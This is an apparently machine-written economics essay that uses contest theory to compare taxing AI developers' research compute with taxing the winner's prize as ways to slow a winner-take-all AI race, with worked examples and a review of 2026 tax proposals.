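# Taxing the prize or taxing the effort in a winner-take-all AI race

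## How an AI race works as a contest

In economics, a contest is a competition in which participants spend resources to win a prize and don't get those resources back, whether they win or lose. The theory grew out of Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying in the 1960s, and economists have since applied it to lawsuits, elections, wars and patent races. AI development now has much the same form. A few companies spend heavily to get ahead of one another because they expect the leader to gain far more than anyone else. A government that wants to slow this race could tax what the developers spend on racing, such as the computing power ("compute") they use for research, or it could tax what the winner gains. Which tax would slow the race more depends on how much each developer chooses to spend and why, which contest theory describes with a short formula.

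The prize, V, is everything the winner gains over a loser, in money or in power. *Strategically equivalent contests* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2014) finds that effort in a two-player contest with a payment for each place depends only on the gap between the payments. A race that pays 100 to the winner and 10 to the loser therefore draws as much effort as one that pays 90 to the winner and nothing to the loser.

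Effort, x, is what a racer puts into getting ahead, and each unit costs c. This cost is sunk, so the racer pays cx whether it wins or loses. In an ordinary auction, by contrast, only the winner pays, so the bidders' total payment never exceeds the winning bid. Each racer in a contest weighs its own spending against its own chance of winning the whole prize. Because several racers do this for a single prize, their combined spending can add up to most of what the prize is worth.

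### The Tullock contest

Tullock's model of 1980 treats the race like a lottery in which effort buys tickets. More effort raises a racer's chance of winning but never makes winning certain. If one racer puts in x and each of its n−1 rivals puts in y, its chance of winning is

xᵐ / (xᵐ + (n−1)yᵐ)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly a lead in effort raises the odds of winning. A racer that spends 40 against two rivals that spend 20 each wins half the time if m = 1, two thirds of the time if m = 2, and about 41 percent of the time if m = ½. If m = 0, effort makes no difference to the odds.

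The racer's expected gain is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its costs:

V·xᵐ / (xᵐ + (n−1)yᵐ) − cx

It raises its effort until one more unit adds as much to the expected prize as it costs. Taking the derivative with respect to x and setting it to zero gives

V·m·xᵐ⁻¹·(n−1)yᵐ / (xᵐ + (n−1)yᵐ)² = c

Equal racers facing the same choice end up at the same effort, so y = x. The top of the fraction is then m(n−1)V·x²ᵐ⁻¹ and the bottom is n²x²ᵐ. Most of the powers of x cancel, which leaves m(n−1)V/(n²x) = c, or

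**x = m(n−1)V/(n²c)**

This is an equilibrium, because no racer can do better by changing its effort while the others keep to theirs. Corchón proves in *The theory of contests* that it is the only equilibrium when m is at most 1.

In the example used from here on, three developers race for a prize of 90, a unit of effort costs 1, and m = 1. Each then spends 1 × 2 × 90/9 = 20, and total effort is 60. Each wins a third of the time, so each expects 30 from the prize, pays 20 and comes out 10 ahead. If the others stayed at 20, a developer that cut its effort to 10 would expect to gain only 8, and one that raised it to 30 would expect about 8.6, so neither change is worth making.

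All three developers would be better off if they could agree to do less. At an effort of 5 each, every developer would still win a third of the time, and its expected payoff would rise from 10 to 25. But a developer that broke the agreement and went back to an effort of 20 would win two thirds of the time and raise its expected payoff to 40. Two heads of AI companies have described their position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

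Economists call the share of the prize that racers use up in competing for it rent dissipation ("rent" is the older word for the prize in studies of lobbying). In the Tullock contest, total spending is ncx = m(n−1)V/n. When m = 1, two racers together spend half the value of the prize, three spend two thirds and ten spend nine tenths. As the field grows, each racer spends less, but total spending rises and each racer expects to gain less. With a prize of 90, each racer spends 20 in a field of three and 8.1 in a field of ten, where each expects to gain 0.9.

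Actual spending does not always follow the formula. Lobbyists often spend very little on favours worth a great deal, which economists call the Tullock paradox, while volunteers in laboratory contests have spent more than the prize was worth. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) describes both patterns and attributes them to the value people put on a prize growing more slowly than its size in money, so that contestants spend a smaller share of a large prize than of a small one. If a prize of 90 were worth only 45 to each of the three developers in the example, they would spend 10 each and use up a third of it. This is a reason to expect developers to spend less than the formula predicts on a prize as large as leadership in AI, at least as far as the prize is money. It is much less clear that the value people put on power follows the same pattern.

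### The all-pay auction

At the other extreme is the all-pay auction, where luck plays no part. The racer with the highest effort wins, and all racers spend their effort whether they win or lose. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, note that the Tullock contest becomes an all-pay auction as m grows without limit.

No fixed level of effort can last in this kind of race. Suppose two racers each planned to spend 50 on a prize of 90. Either could win for certain by spending 51, the other could answer with 52, and so on up towards 90. Near 90, a racer that expects to lose does better to spend nothing, and its rival then has no reason to spend 90. The racers therefore choose their effort at random, so that neither can plan to outspend the other by a little.

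Baye and his co-authors calculate that, in the equilibrium where three equal racers all behave alike, the chance that a given racer spends less than cx is the square root of cx/V. A racer that spends cx therefore beats both rivals with probability cx/V, so on average it wins back cx and breaks even, whatever it spends. With a prize of 90 and a unit cost of 1, each developer spends less than 10 a third of the time, more than 40 a third of the time, and 30 on average.

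Total effort then averages V/c, which is 90 in the example, and each racer's expected gain is zero. In any single race, the three together may spend far less than the prize or a good deal more. When three or more equal racers compete, there are also infinitely many lopsided equilibria, including one in which one developer stays out and the other two average 45 each. Baye and colleagues show that the expected total effort and the expected gain are the same in all of them.

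For three developers, a prize of 90 and a unit cost of 1, the results line up as follows.

| Contest | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock, m = ½ | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Tullock, m = 1 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Tullock, m = 1.5 | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| All-pay auction | 30 (average) | 90 (average) | 0 |

The Tullock formula stops working above m = 1.5 in this example. In general, each racer's expected gain is V(n − m(n−1))/n², which falls below zero once m exceeds n/(n−1), and a racer that expects a loss would rather not enter. For two equal racers the limit is m = 2, and Mealem and Nitzan, in *Contest effort*, cite a proof that from that point on the contest has an equilibrium with the same results as the all-pay auction. So a race can use up the full value of its prize even when luck still plays a fair part in who wins.

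### Effort and prize in AI development

An AI developer's effort is mainly research compute, followed by the staff who use it. The research group Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending in 2025 at $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went on research compute, $2.9 billion on staff and $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers. The compute that serves customers does not count as effort here, because it provides a service they buy. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

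Only part of this spending is sunk. A developer that falls behind can still use its chips to serve customers, but it cannot recover the compute it used to train a model that came second. Long contracts commit developers further. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. According to the same account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve AI that improves AI.

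The plainest part of the prize is market dominance. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three labs that each keep a business worth one unit if they survive, while one of them also wins commercial leadership worth three units. The winner ends up with four units and a loser with one, so V, the difference, is three.

The larger and more doubtful item is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, possibly including governments. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, which cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), requires the lead to be enough for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes it as the ability to get one's way "across all levers of power" indefinitely. The case for expecting such an advantage depends on AI speeding up AI research. *The three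 main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of expert statements, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of months could be decisive because, in a fast enough takeoff, months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counters that it is not obvious the winner would dominate the losers in this way.

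Racers act on the prize they expect, so they compete even while that dispute is unresolved. To a developer that cares only about averages, a one-in-ten chance that winning brings an advantage worth 900 is as good a reason to spend as a prize known to be worth 90. The size of the prize, V, is separate from the decisiveness of the contest, m, which measures how reliably effort leads to winning. A race for world domination could still be decided by a lucky research result, in which case V would be enormous and m modest. Gan's model is also only moderately decisive. Its odds depend on the gap in arrival dates rather than the ratio of efforts, and a lab a full year ahead of two tied rivals wins the commercial prize 55 percent of the time. Gan chose that sensitivity so that the model's labs would put half their compute into research, and did not base it on measurements of the industry.

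### Shared hazard

So far a racer can lose only its own spending. Shared hazard is the risk of a catastrophe that harms every racer, whoever causes it. The usual example is a loss of control over an advanced AI system. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what every lab stood to gain. Suppose three labs each have a stake worth 30, and one of them speeds up in a way that adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. The expected loss to the three together is 0.9, but the lab that sped up counts only its own share of 0.3. No lab counts the losses of people outside the industry.

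*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that because a catastrophe would harm every player equally, that harm doesn't affect the choice between moving first and waiting, and fear of the rival decides it. This holds only if the danger is the same whichever player moves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. If one of two equally advanced firms stops while the other continues, it gives up profits without reducing the risk, but if both stop, they avoid any further risk. So when the risk is high relative to the profit from continuing, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but not otherwise. Gan's labs fall in between, because each lab's speed adds something to the total danger. How much a shared danger restrains a racer therefore depends on how much of that danger the racer can remove by holding back.

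Effort in a contest can be useful. Corchón separates contests that produce nothing useful, which a planner would stop, from research contests, which a planner might subsidise. Much AI research is of the second kind. Racing effort does harm when it only moves the prize from one developer to another, or when it brings dangerous systems faster than safety work can keep up.

Recklessness is a different harm from speed, and Gan's figures show that one can change without the other. Three racing labs put half their compute into research and 5 percent into safety. They get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes top experts in every field in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If all the labs instead use the single research share that maximises their joint payoff, this takes 69 months and the probability falls to 6 percent. Safety work stays at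 5 percent of compute, so the whole reduction comes from slowing down. Gan also models labs that are free to race but must each put 25 percent into safety. They raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent. The starting figure of 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

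Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar split in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive work. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they also make its arrival more dangerous depends on the size of the market. A racer therefore decides both how much to invest and how much safety work to skip. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing shortens the time for safety research and draws resources away from it, and that those willing to drop safety may arrive first.

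### Where the two taxes enter

An effort tax at rate t is a tax on racing inputs such as research compute. Every racer pays it, win or lose, and it raises the cost of a unit of effort from c to (1+t)c. Equilibrium effort in the Tullock contest becomes

x = m(n−1)V / (n²(1+t)c)

and average total effort in the all-pay auction becomes V/((1+t)c).

A prize tax at rate τ takes that fraction of what the winner gains, with no deduction for what the winner spent on racing. Only the winner pays it, but every racer expects to pay it on winning, so all of them now compete for (1−τ)V. If the tax reaches the whole prize, effort in the Tullock contest becomes

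x = m(n−1)(1−τ)V / (n²c)

and average total effort in the all-pay auction becomes (1−τ)V/c. In all four expressions the prize and the unit cost appear only as a ratio, V/c, and the argument that the two taxes do the same thing starts from there.

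## The case that the two taxes do the same thing

A prize tax reduces the value of winning, and an effort tax raises the cost of racing. Contest theory's baseline result, which follows from a single division, is that a developer responds to both taxes in exactly the same way if the government sets matching rates.

### The proof

Let p be a racer's chance of winning, which depends on its own effort x and on the efforts of its rivals. If the government levies both taxes at once, the racer's expected gain is

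p(1−τ)V − (1+t)cx

Dividing by (1+t) gives

p · [(1−τ)/(1+t)] · V − cx

The division scales down the gain but does not change which level of effort makes it largest, just as converting a company's accounts from dollars to euros does not change which product earns the most. The divided expression is the expected gain of a racer in an untaxed contest for a prize of (1−τ)/(1+t) times V. Each racer's best reply to its rivals therefore depends on the two tax rates only through that ratio, so any two combinations of taxes with the same ratio produce the same race.

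An effort tax at rate t has the same effect on effort as a prize tax at τ = t/(1+t). Effort taxes of 25, 100 and 300 percent therefore match prize taxes of 20, 50 and 75 percent. The percentages differ only because governments would quote them on different bases. A 100 percent effort tax takes half of a racer's total outlay, including the tax, just as a 50 percent prize tax takes half of the winner's prize.

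The two taxes can also be combined. A 25 percent prize tax and a 50 percent effort tax give a ratio of 0.75/1.5, which is again one half. A research subsidy counts as a negative effort tax, so a government that took 20 percent of the prize and paid 20 percent of every developer's research costs would have a ratio of 0.8/0.8 and would not slow the race.

The proof holds for any rule that turns effort into a chance of winning. In the Tullock contest, effort is proportional to the prize, so either tax cuts total effort in the running example from 60 to 30. In the all-pay auction, either tax halves the range from which the developers draw their efforts, so average total effort falls from 90 to 45.

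A simple patent race gives the same answer. Suppose each developer buys a research programme at the start, and its chance of a breakthrough in any given week is proportional to the size of the programme. A developer's chance of finishing first is then its share of total effort, which is the Tullock contest with m = 1. Chowdhury and Sheremeta cite a more general 2003 proof by Baye and Hoppe, which gives the conditions under which patent races and research tournaments are equivalent to Tullock's lobbying contest. In the patent race, less total effort also delays the breakthrough. If each unit of effort produces one breakthrough per hundred years on average, a total effort of 60 produces a winner after an average of 20 months, and a total effort of 30 after 40 months.

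The two taxes also do the same thing when costs rise faster than effort. Suppose that good researchers and electricity run short as a developer expands, so that the cost of effort grows with its square. Halving the ratio then cuts effort in a Tullock contest by only 29 percent, whichever tax is used.

### Revenue and burden

The two taxes differ in who ends up with the money. Under the 100 percent effort tax, each of the three developers in the Tullock contest spends 10 on 10 units of effort and pays another 10 in tax. Its expected winnings are a third of 90, or 30, so its expected profit is 10, the same as with no tax. Under the 50 percent prize tax, it also spends 10 on effort, but its expected winnings are a third of 45, or 15, so its expected profit is 5.

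| Contest | Tax | Total effort | Tax revenue | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock, m = 1 | None | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Tullock, m = 1 | 100% effort tax | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Tullock, m = 1 | 50% prize tax | 30 | 45 | 5 |
| All-pay auction | None | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| All-pay auction | 100% effort tax | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| All-pay auction | 50% prize tax | 45 | 45 | 0 |

(The all-pay figures for effort are averages, and so is the revenue from the effort tax there. The prize tax brings in 45 every time.)

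The tax can raise 30 at no net cost to the developers because the revenue comes entirely from spending that cancelled out. Each developer was already spending 20 on the race, but spending more didn't help any of them win more often, because the others spent more too. With the tax, each still pays 20, but half of it goes to the treasury instead of buying compute.

Glazer and Konrad (1999), in *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, established results of this kind for firms that lobby for a favour. They considered taxes on lobbying expenditure and on realized profits, in contests where the highest bidder wins and those where a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. They found conditions under which a tax raises revenue without burdening anyone and leaves the firms' profits unchanged. Under some conditions, a tax does not reduce effort at all, which would make it useless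 for slowing a race. In Chowdhury and Sheremeta's restatement, the winner pays the profit tax only on what remains after its own costs, so it differs from the prize tax used here.

The choice of tax can shift money between developers and the treasury, and the amount depends on how much of the prize the race uses up. In a Tullock contest between equal racers, a prize tax at rate τ raises τV. An effort tax that slows the race equally raises τV multiplied by the share of the prize that racers would use up without a tax. With a prize of 90 and m = 1, a 50 percent prize tax raises 45 however many developers compete, while the matching effort tax raises 22.5 from two developers and 40.5 from ten. In the all-pay auction, the two taxes raise the same revenue on average because the race uses up the whole prize on average.

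Developers therefore have a reason to lobby for the effort tax. For any given effort and chance of winning, a racer's expected gain under an effort tax is (1+t) times its gain under the matching prize tax, because the proof divides the first by (1+t) to get the second. At the rates in the example, the gain is twice as large. A racer that expects a positive gain will thus prefer the effort tax, and one that expects to break even will be indifferent. In the Tullock example, each developer would pay up to 5 to get the effort tax, and the treasury would collect 15 less than under the prize tax.

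This gives a government some reason to be wary of the industry's advice. The model predicts that developers will prefer a compute tax to a tax on winnings when both slow the race equally, so their asking for a compute tax is no evidence that it works better. Chip makers would have no such preference, because their sales to the racers fall by the same amount under either tax.

### When racers value the prize differently

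The analysis so far has assumed that all developers value winning equally and know that they do. In practice, one company may expect leadership in AI to bring lasting dominance while another expects a profitable but ordinary business, and neither can be sure what the other believes. *Subsidy and Taxation in All-Pay Auctions under Incomplete Information* (Sela and Minchuk, 2021) studies taxes in an all-pay auction where each contestant knows what the prize is worth to itself, but knows only the range and likelihood of its rivals' possible values.

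The equivalence still holds after this change because the division in the proof works for each racer separately, whatever value that racer puts on the prize. The result that an effort tax leaves racers no worse off also still holds. Sela and Minchuk find that changing the cost of effort rescales contestants' effort but does not change their expected gain. They also find that, when the cost of effort is linear, effort and tax revenue under the tax add up to the effort made before it.

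Under their prize tax, the winner pays a fixed sum rather than a percentage, and a contestant that values the prize at less than this sum stays out. Minchuk and Sela (2024), in *Carrots and sticks*, examined a different tax on winners, which takes a share of the winner's profit after costs and gives the losers no relief. Both papers rank their tax on the winner above a tax on effort, at least when costs rise linearly. These rankings do not necessarily mean that a prize tax is the better way to slow a race.

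The results in both papers are for a contest organiser who wants to maximise total effort plus tax revenue. That is a sensible aim for someone running a research competition, and much of the literature on taxing contests uses it. Mealem and Nitzan, for instance, also look for the tax that maximises the organiser's revenue. But a government worried about an AI race wants less effort, and adding effort to revenue counts every unit of extra racing as a benefit.

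A numerical example shows the difference. Two developers compete in an all-pay auction with a unit cost of 1, and each privately values the prize at between 0 and 90, with every value equally likely. The formulas in the two papers give the following averages.

| Tax | Total effort | Tax revenue | Effort plus revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 50% effort tax | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 100% effort tax | 15 | 15 | 30 |
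| 50% prize tax | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 50% tax on the winner's profit | 24.5 | 20.5 | 45 |
| Fixed charge of 45 on the winner | 3.75 | 33.75 | 37.5 |

Minchuk and Sela compare their tax on the winner's profit with an effort tax at the same rate. At 50 percent, the profit tax does better, scoring 45 against 30 for the effort tax. But total effort is 24.5 under the profit tax and 20 under the effort tax, so a government that wants a slower race would prefer the effort tax.

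The profit tax is weak because the winner can deduct its spending. A developer that places the highest possible value on the prize is almost certain to win, so it can expect the deduction to cover half of its spending. The tax also takes half of its prize, but the two effects cancel out, and Minchuk and Sela prove that such a contestant does not reduce its effort. In an AI race, this would be the developer that expects the most from winning, which is probably the one a government would most like to slow down. Minchuk and Sela also consider reimbursing the losers for the same share of their costs, in which case every contestant makes the same effort as it would with no tax.

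The fixed charge leads to the opposite correction. Sela and Minchuk calculate that a charge of half the highest possible value, 45 in this example, gives the organiser its best score, 25 percent more than with no tax. They attribute its advantage over an effort tax to greater total effort, but in this example effort falls by seven eighths and the high score comes almost entirely from revenue. A quarter of the time, both developers value the prize at less than 45 and neither races. So the tax they recommend for getting the most out of contestants would also be the most effective one in the table for a government that wants to slow the race.

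A fixed charge of 45 is a much heavier tax, because it takes at least half of the prize from every possible winner and all of it from many of them. Its larger effect on effort therefore does not show that a fixed charge is a better instrument than a percentage. An effort tax would have to reach 700 percent to reduce total effort as much. The fair comparison is between taxes that slow the race equally, such as the 100 percent effort tax and the 50 percent prize tax, which both leave effort at 15. The treasury collects 15 under the effort tax and 30 under the prize tax, while the developers together keep 30 under the first and 15 under the second.

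### What the result assumes

The proof works only if (1−τ) multiplies everything a racer could win and (1+t) multiplies everything it spends on winning. Nothing else in the racer's payoff may depend on its effort.

The condition on winnings requires a prize that the government can tax in full. Profits may qualify, but it is hard to see how a government could tax a military lead or a founder's place in history. The prize tax must also apply before developers deduct their racing costs. The condition on spending requires the government to tax every racing input. If it taxes compute but not salaries, developers can buy fewer chips and hire more researchers, so the tax slows them less than one at the same rate on all inputs would.

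The requirement that nothing else be at stake is at least as hard to meet. A developer may have an existing business that a catastrophe would destroy, or its managers may fear the catastrophe for its own sake. Neither tax changes the size of that loss, but the developer weighs it against a smaller prize under a prize tax and against more expensive effort under an effort tax, so the two taxes may lead it to different decisions.

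The number of racers must also be fixed. An effort tax leaves each racer a larger expected gain than the matching prize tax does, so developers that would drop out under the prize tax may stay in. The assumption that racers are equal matters less. The proof holds for unequal racers as long as they all stay in the race and pay the same rates, but the comparison of revenue and burden in the Tullock example would change.

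The equivalence also assumes that the racers care only about average outcomes, not risk. In the Tullock example, a developer ends up either 70 ahead or 20 behind under the effort tax, and either 35 ahead or 10 behind under the prize tax. Someone who cares only about averages makes the same choice in both cases, but a cautious manager might not, since the effort tax doubles both the possible gain and the possible loss. Chowdhury and Sheremeta warn that equivalence results like this one may fail outside the model for such reasons. In laboratory contests, people are usually averse to risk, make mistakes, and enjoy winning for its own sake. That enjoyment is another part of the prize that a government can't tax.

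People who accept the algebra can still disagree about which tax to use, because they may differ on which of these assumptions fail in an AI race and by how much.

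## The case for taxing effort

Developers pay an effort tax while they are still racing, but a prize tax isn't due until one of them has won, and they may doubt that any government will collect it then. Suppose the three developers in the running example see only an even chance that the winner will pay a 50 percent prize tax. Each then races for an expected prize of 67.5 instead of 45, so total effort falls from 60 to 45 instead of to 30. Developers would pay the matching effort tax whenever they paid for compute, so its effect doesn't depend on what they believe about future governments.

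The leading developers also have little profit to tax at present. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), a catalogue of options for American lawmakers, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. But they buy a great deal of compute, which a tax office could count. Even outsiders can estimate it fairly closely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips based on the electrical power OpenAI disclosed, and 1.64 million based on its reported cloud spending. The estimate for Google DeepMind is much rougher, from about 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of the company, but a tax office could demand those records.

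An effort tax also reaches every racer that has to buy inputs in the taxing country, including one that wants power more than money and would care little about a tax on its profits.

In a Tullock contest, a higher tax on effort slows the racers more and raises more money, as long as they stay in the race, because together they spend the same share of the prize whatever compute costs. In the example, an effort tax of 100 percent leaves total effort at 30 and raises 30, while one of 300 percent leaves effort at 15 and raises 45. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax on AI cannot both slow it down and raise much money, because a tax that sharply reduces an activity also shrinks what there is to tax. Their argument fits ordinary customers, who buy less when prices rise, but not racers whose total spending stays the same.

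### Research compute and customer compute

Economists' usual objection to a compute tax is that compute is an input to other goods. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, lists drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection among the activities the tax would make more expensive. This is a good objection to taxing compute that serves customers, but it is weaker for research compute, because part of what a racer spends on research only cancels out its rivals' spending. Albrecht also suggests that compute may deserve a subsidy because people learn from one another's work with it, although he is sceptical of such arguments in general. If he is right, this learning is probably greatest in research. The case for an effort tax therefore depends on the harm from racing exceeding the benefits of its by-products, such as this learning.

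In 2024, OpenAI spent $4 billion on training and research and $1.8 billion on running models for users, according to reported figures collected by Epoch AI. By 2025, each use took roughly half of the company's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

A tax on all of a developer's compute taxes both effort and the prize, because it also makes serving customers more expensive for the winner. Suppose the prize of 90 is 150 in sales minus 60 for the compute that serves customers. A 25 percent tax on research compute alone cuts total effort from 60 to 48. If the tax covers all compute and the winner can't raise its prices, the prize also shrinks to 75, and total effort falls to 40. A 50 percent tax on research compute alone would slow the race just as much, and customers would pay nothing extra.

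The narrower tax is harder to write. A law that covered only the final training run of each model would miss most of the effort, because Epoch AI finds that final runs are a small share of research compute at all three companies it examined. The rest goes to experiments and models that are never released. An inspector also can't distinguish research from serving customers by looking at the hardware. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak demand, which suggests that the same chips can do both in one day. Researchers also increasingly work by running finished models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the spending of OpenAI's own researchers on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. A tax on research compute would therefore have to rely on the developer's own records of whom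 the work is for. Albrecht expects companies to relabel their compute to escape any narrow definition.

A tax on tokens avoids this difficulty but mostly doesn't fall on the effort put into the race. Tokens are the units of text in which developers measure and sell the use of their models, so a tax on tokens sold falls on sales, which are part of the prize. It can even increase research. If developers can't get more chips, they must divide the ones they have between customers and research, and each chip they give to research costs them the sales it would have earned. A 20 percent tax on sales lowers that cost from 1 to 0.8. If the whole prize is future sales and the tax takes 20 percent of those too, V/c stays the same and so does research. But if 60 of the prize is future sales and 30 is power or prestige, the prize falls only from 90 to 78. V/c then rises from 90 to 97.5, and total research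 effort rises from 60 to 65.

The result is different when chips are plentiful, because a developer then weighs research against the price of another chip, which a token tax doesn't change. Total effort falls from 60 to 52. But chips are currently scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, and Sacra, an investment research site, reports that Anthropic's margin fell in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because it bought $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute.

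### The input taxes proposed in 2026

The best-known token tax is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on August 6. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, September 2026), large AI companies would pay the greater of 2 percent of the value of their tokens and 3 percent of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliates. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent.

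The bill could reach some research, since the summary in PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* applies the 2 percent to tokens processed, not only to tokens sold. But the summary also mentions exclusions for some research, and a company owes only the larger of 2 percent of token value and 3 percent of revenue. An extra token for research therefore adds to the tax only if the company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its revenue. Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, proposed an earlier version that was closer to an effort tax, because it would measure the computing power that companies use to train models as well as to run them. He called slower adoption of AI "a feature as much as a bug", but he meant adoption by employers, and his concern was jobs.

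Senator Ron Wyden's plan comes closest to taxing effort. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by the Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee, outlines a tax of a few percent on data centres' gross receipts. An ordinary receipts tax would miss a company that uses its own data centre for its own research, because the company makes no sale. For the largest operators and customers, the staff would therefore set a minimum taxable amount, equal to the cost of equipment, rent, wages and electricity plus a profit margin, which would apply if it exceeded actual receipts. This would tax research compute whether a developer owned or rented it, but it would tax compute used to serve customers equally. The staff write that their proposals "will not end data center development".

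The other proposals are weaker as effort taxes. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would stop owners of AI data centres from deducting the full price of new equipment in its first year. If they had to spread the deduction over five years, the delay would cost them about 3 percent of the purchase price, assuming a 21 percent corporate tax rate and 8 percent interest. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.5 kilowatts, so the tax would add about 1.5 cents an hour, less than 1 percent of the roughly $1.95 an hour that Epoch AI estimates the chip cost Anthropic in 2024.

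Ramzanali also lists taxes on computer equipment and cloud computing. An equipment tax would apply to every racer that installs chips in the country. A tax on cloud rental would fall unevenly, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab get theirs from their parent companies. Some governments still subsidise the same inputs, which is in effect a negative effort tax. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) describes a plan to charge data centres a fee on their diesel generators but keep a sales tax exemption that was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025.

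| What the tax falls on | Proposal | Stage | Does it reach research compute? | Is slowing AI a stated aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre receipts | Wyden | Staff paper in August, with draft text promised for the autumn | Yes, with all other compute | No |
| Data centre equipment | Warner, S. 5054 | Introduced in the Senate, July 21 | Yes, but weakly | No |
| Data centre electricity | Salinas, H.R. 10102 | Introduced in the House, August | Yes, but very weakly | No |
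| Data centre electricity | Senator Elizabeth Warren | Newspaper and magazine stage: an op-ed in May | Yes, with all other compute | No |
| Chips, cloud computing | Options in Ramzanali | Catalogue, October | Chips yes, cloud only if rented | No, though one aim is less speculative investment |
| Tokens or AI revenue | Casar, H.R. 10044 | In two House committees since August 6 | Mostly not | Only to save jobs |

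Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) found little momentum behind AI legislation in June and quoted Senator Mike Rounds objecting that a tax would slow American AI and send development elsewhere.

People who want a tax to slow something usually want to slow automation. The Cato Institute (2026) quotes the economist Simon Johnson, who sees a compute tax as a "sensible policy lever" for doing so. *Data Taxation*, a proposal on the EA Forum, instead aims to slow progress towards AGI by taxing training data. One commenter suggested taxing only models above a certain fraction of the current leader's size, and charging more the further they exceed that threshold. A compute tax could work the same way, which would spare companies with no chance of winning and raise the threshold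 as the frontier advances.

### Who pays when chips are scarce

A compute tax slows the race only if it raises what developers pay, and in the short run it may not. Suppose chip factories are at full capacity and supply a fixed 60 units of compute. The three developers in the Tullock contest will spend 60 on compute in total, so the price settles at 1 per unit. Under a 100 percent tax, they will still spend 60, tax included. They therefore still pay 1 per unit, of which the chip maker keeps 0.5 and the treasury gets 0.5. The tax cuts the chip maker's margin but doesn't slow the race, because the developers still buy all 60 units.

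This has a limit, because a chip maker won't sell below its cost. If it won't sell for less than 0.7, a tax of up to 43 percent has no effect on the race, but a tax of 100 percent raises the developers' price to 1.4 and cuts total effort to 43. The wider the chip maker's margin, the higher a tax has to be to affect the race.

The signs of scarcity already mentioned support the objection. So does Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. If developers can raise money faster than suppliers can deliver chips, a tax takes something they aren't short of.

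Over a longer period, supply responds. A chip maker that keeps less from each sale has less reason to pay for new factories, and the same goes for companies that build data centres and power plants. Let ε be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which suppliers expand when the price they receive rises by 1 percent. Setting supply equal to what the developers want to buy gives

total effort = 60 × (1+t)^(−ε/(1+ε))

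With a 100 percent tax, total effort stays at 60 if ε is 0. It falls to 42 if ε is 1, to 36 if ε is 3, and to 30, as in the basic model, if suppliers can expand without limit at the same price.

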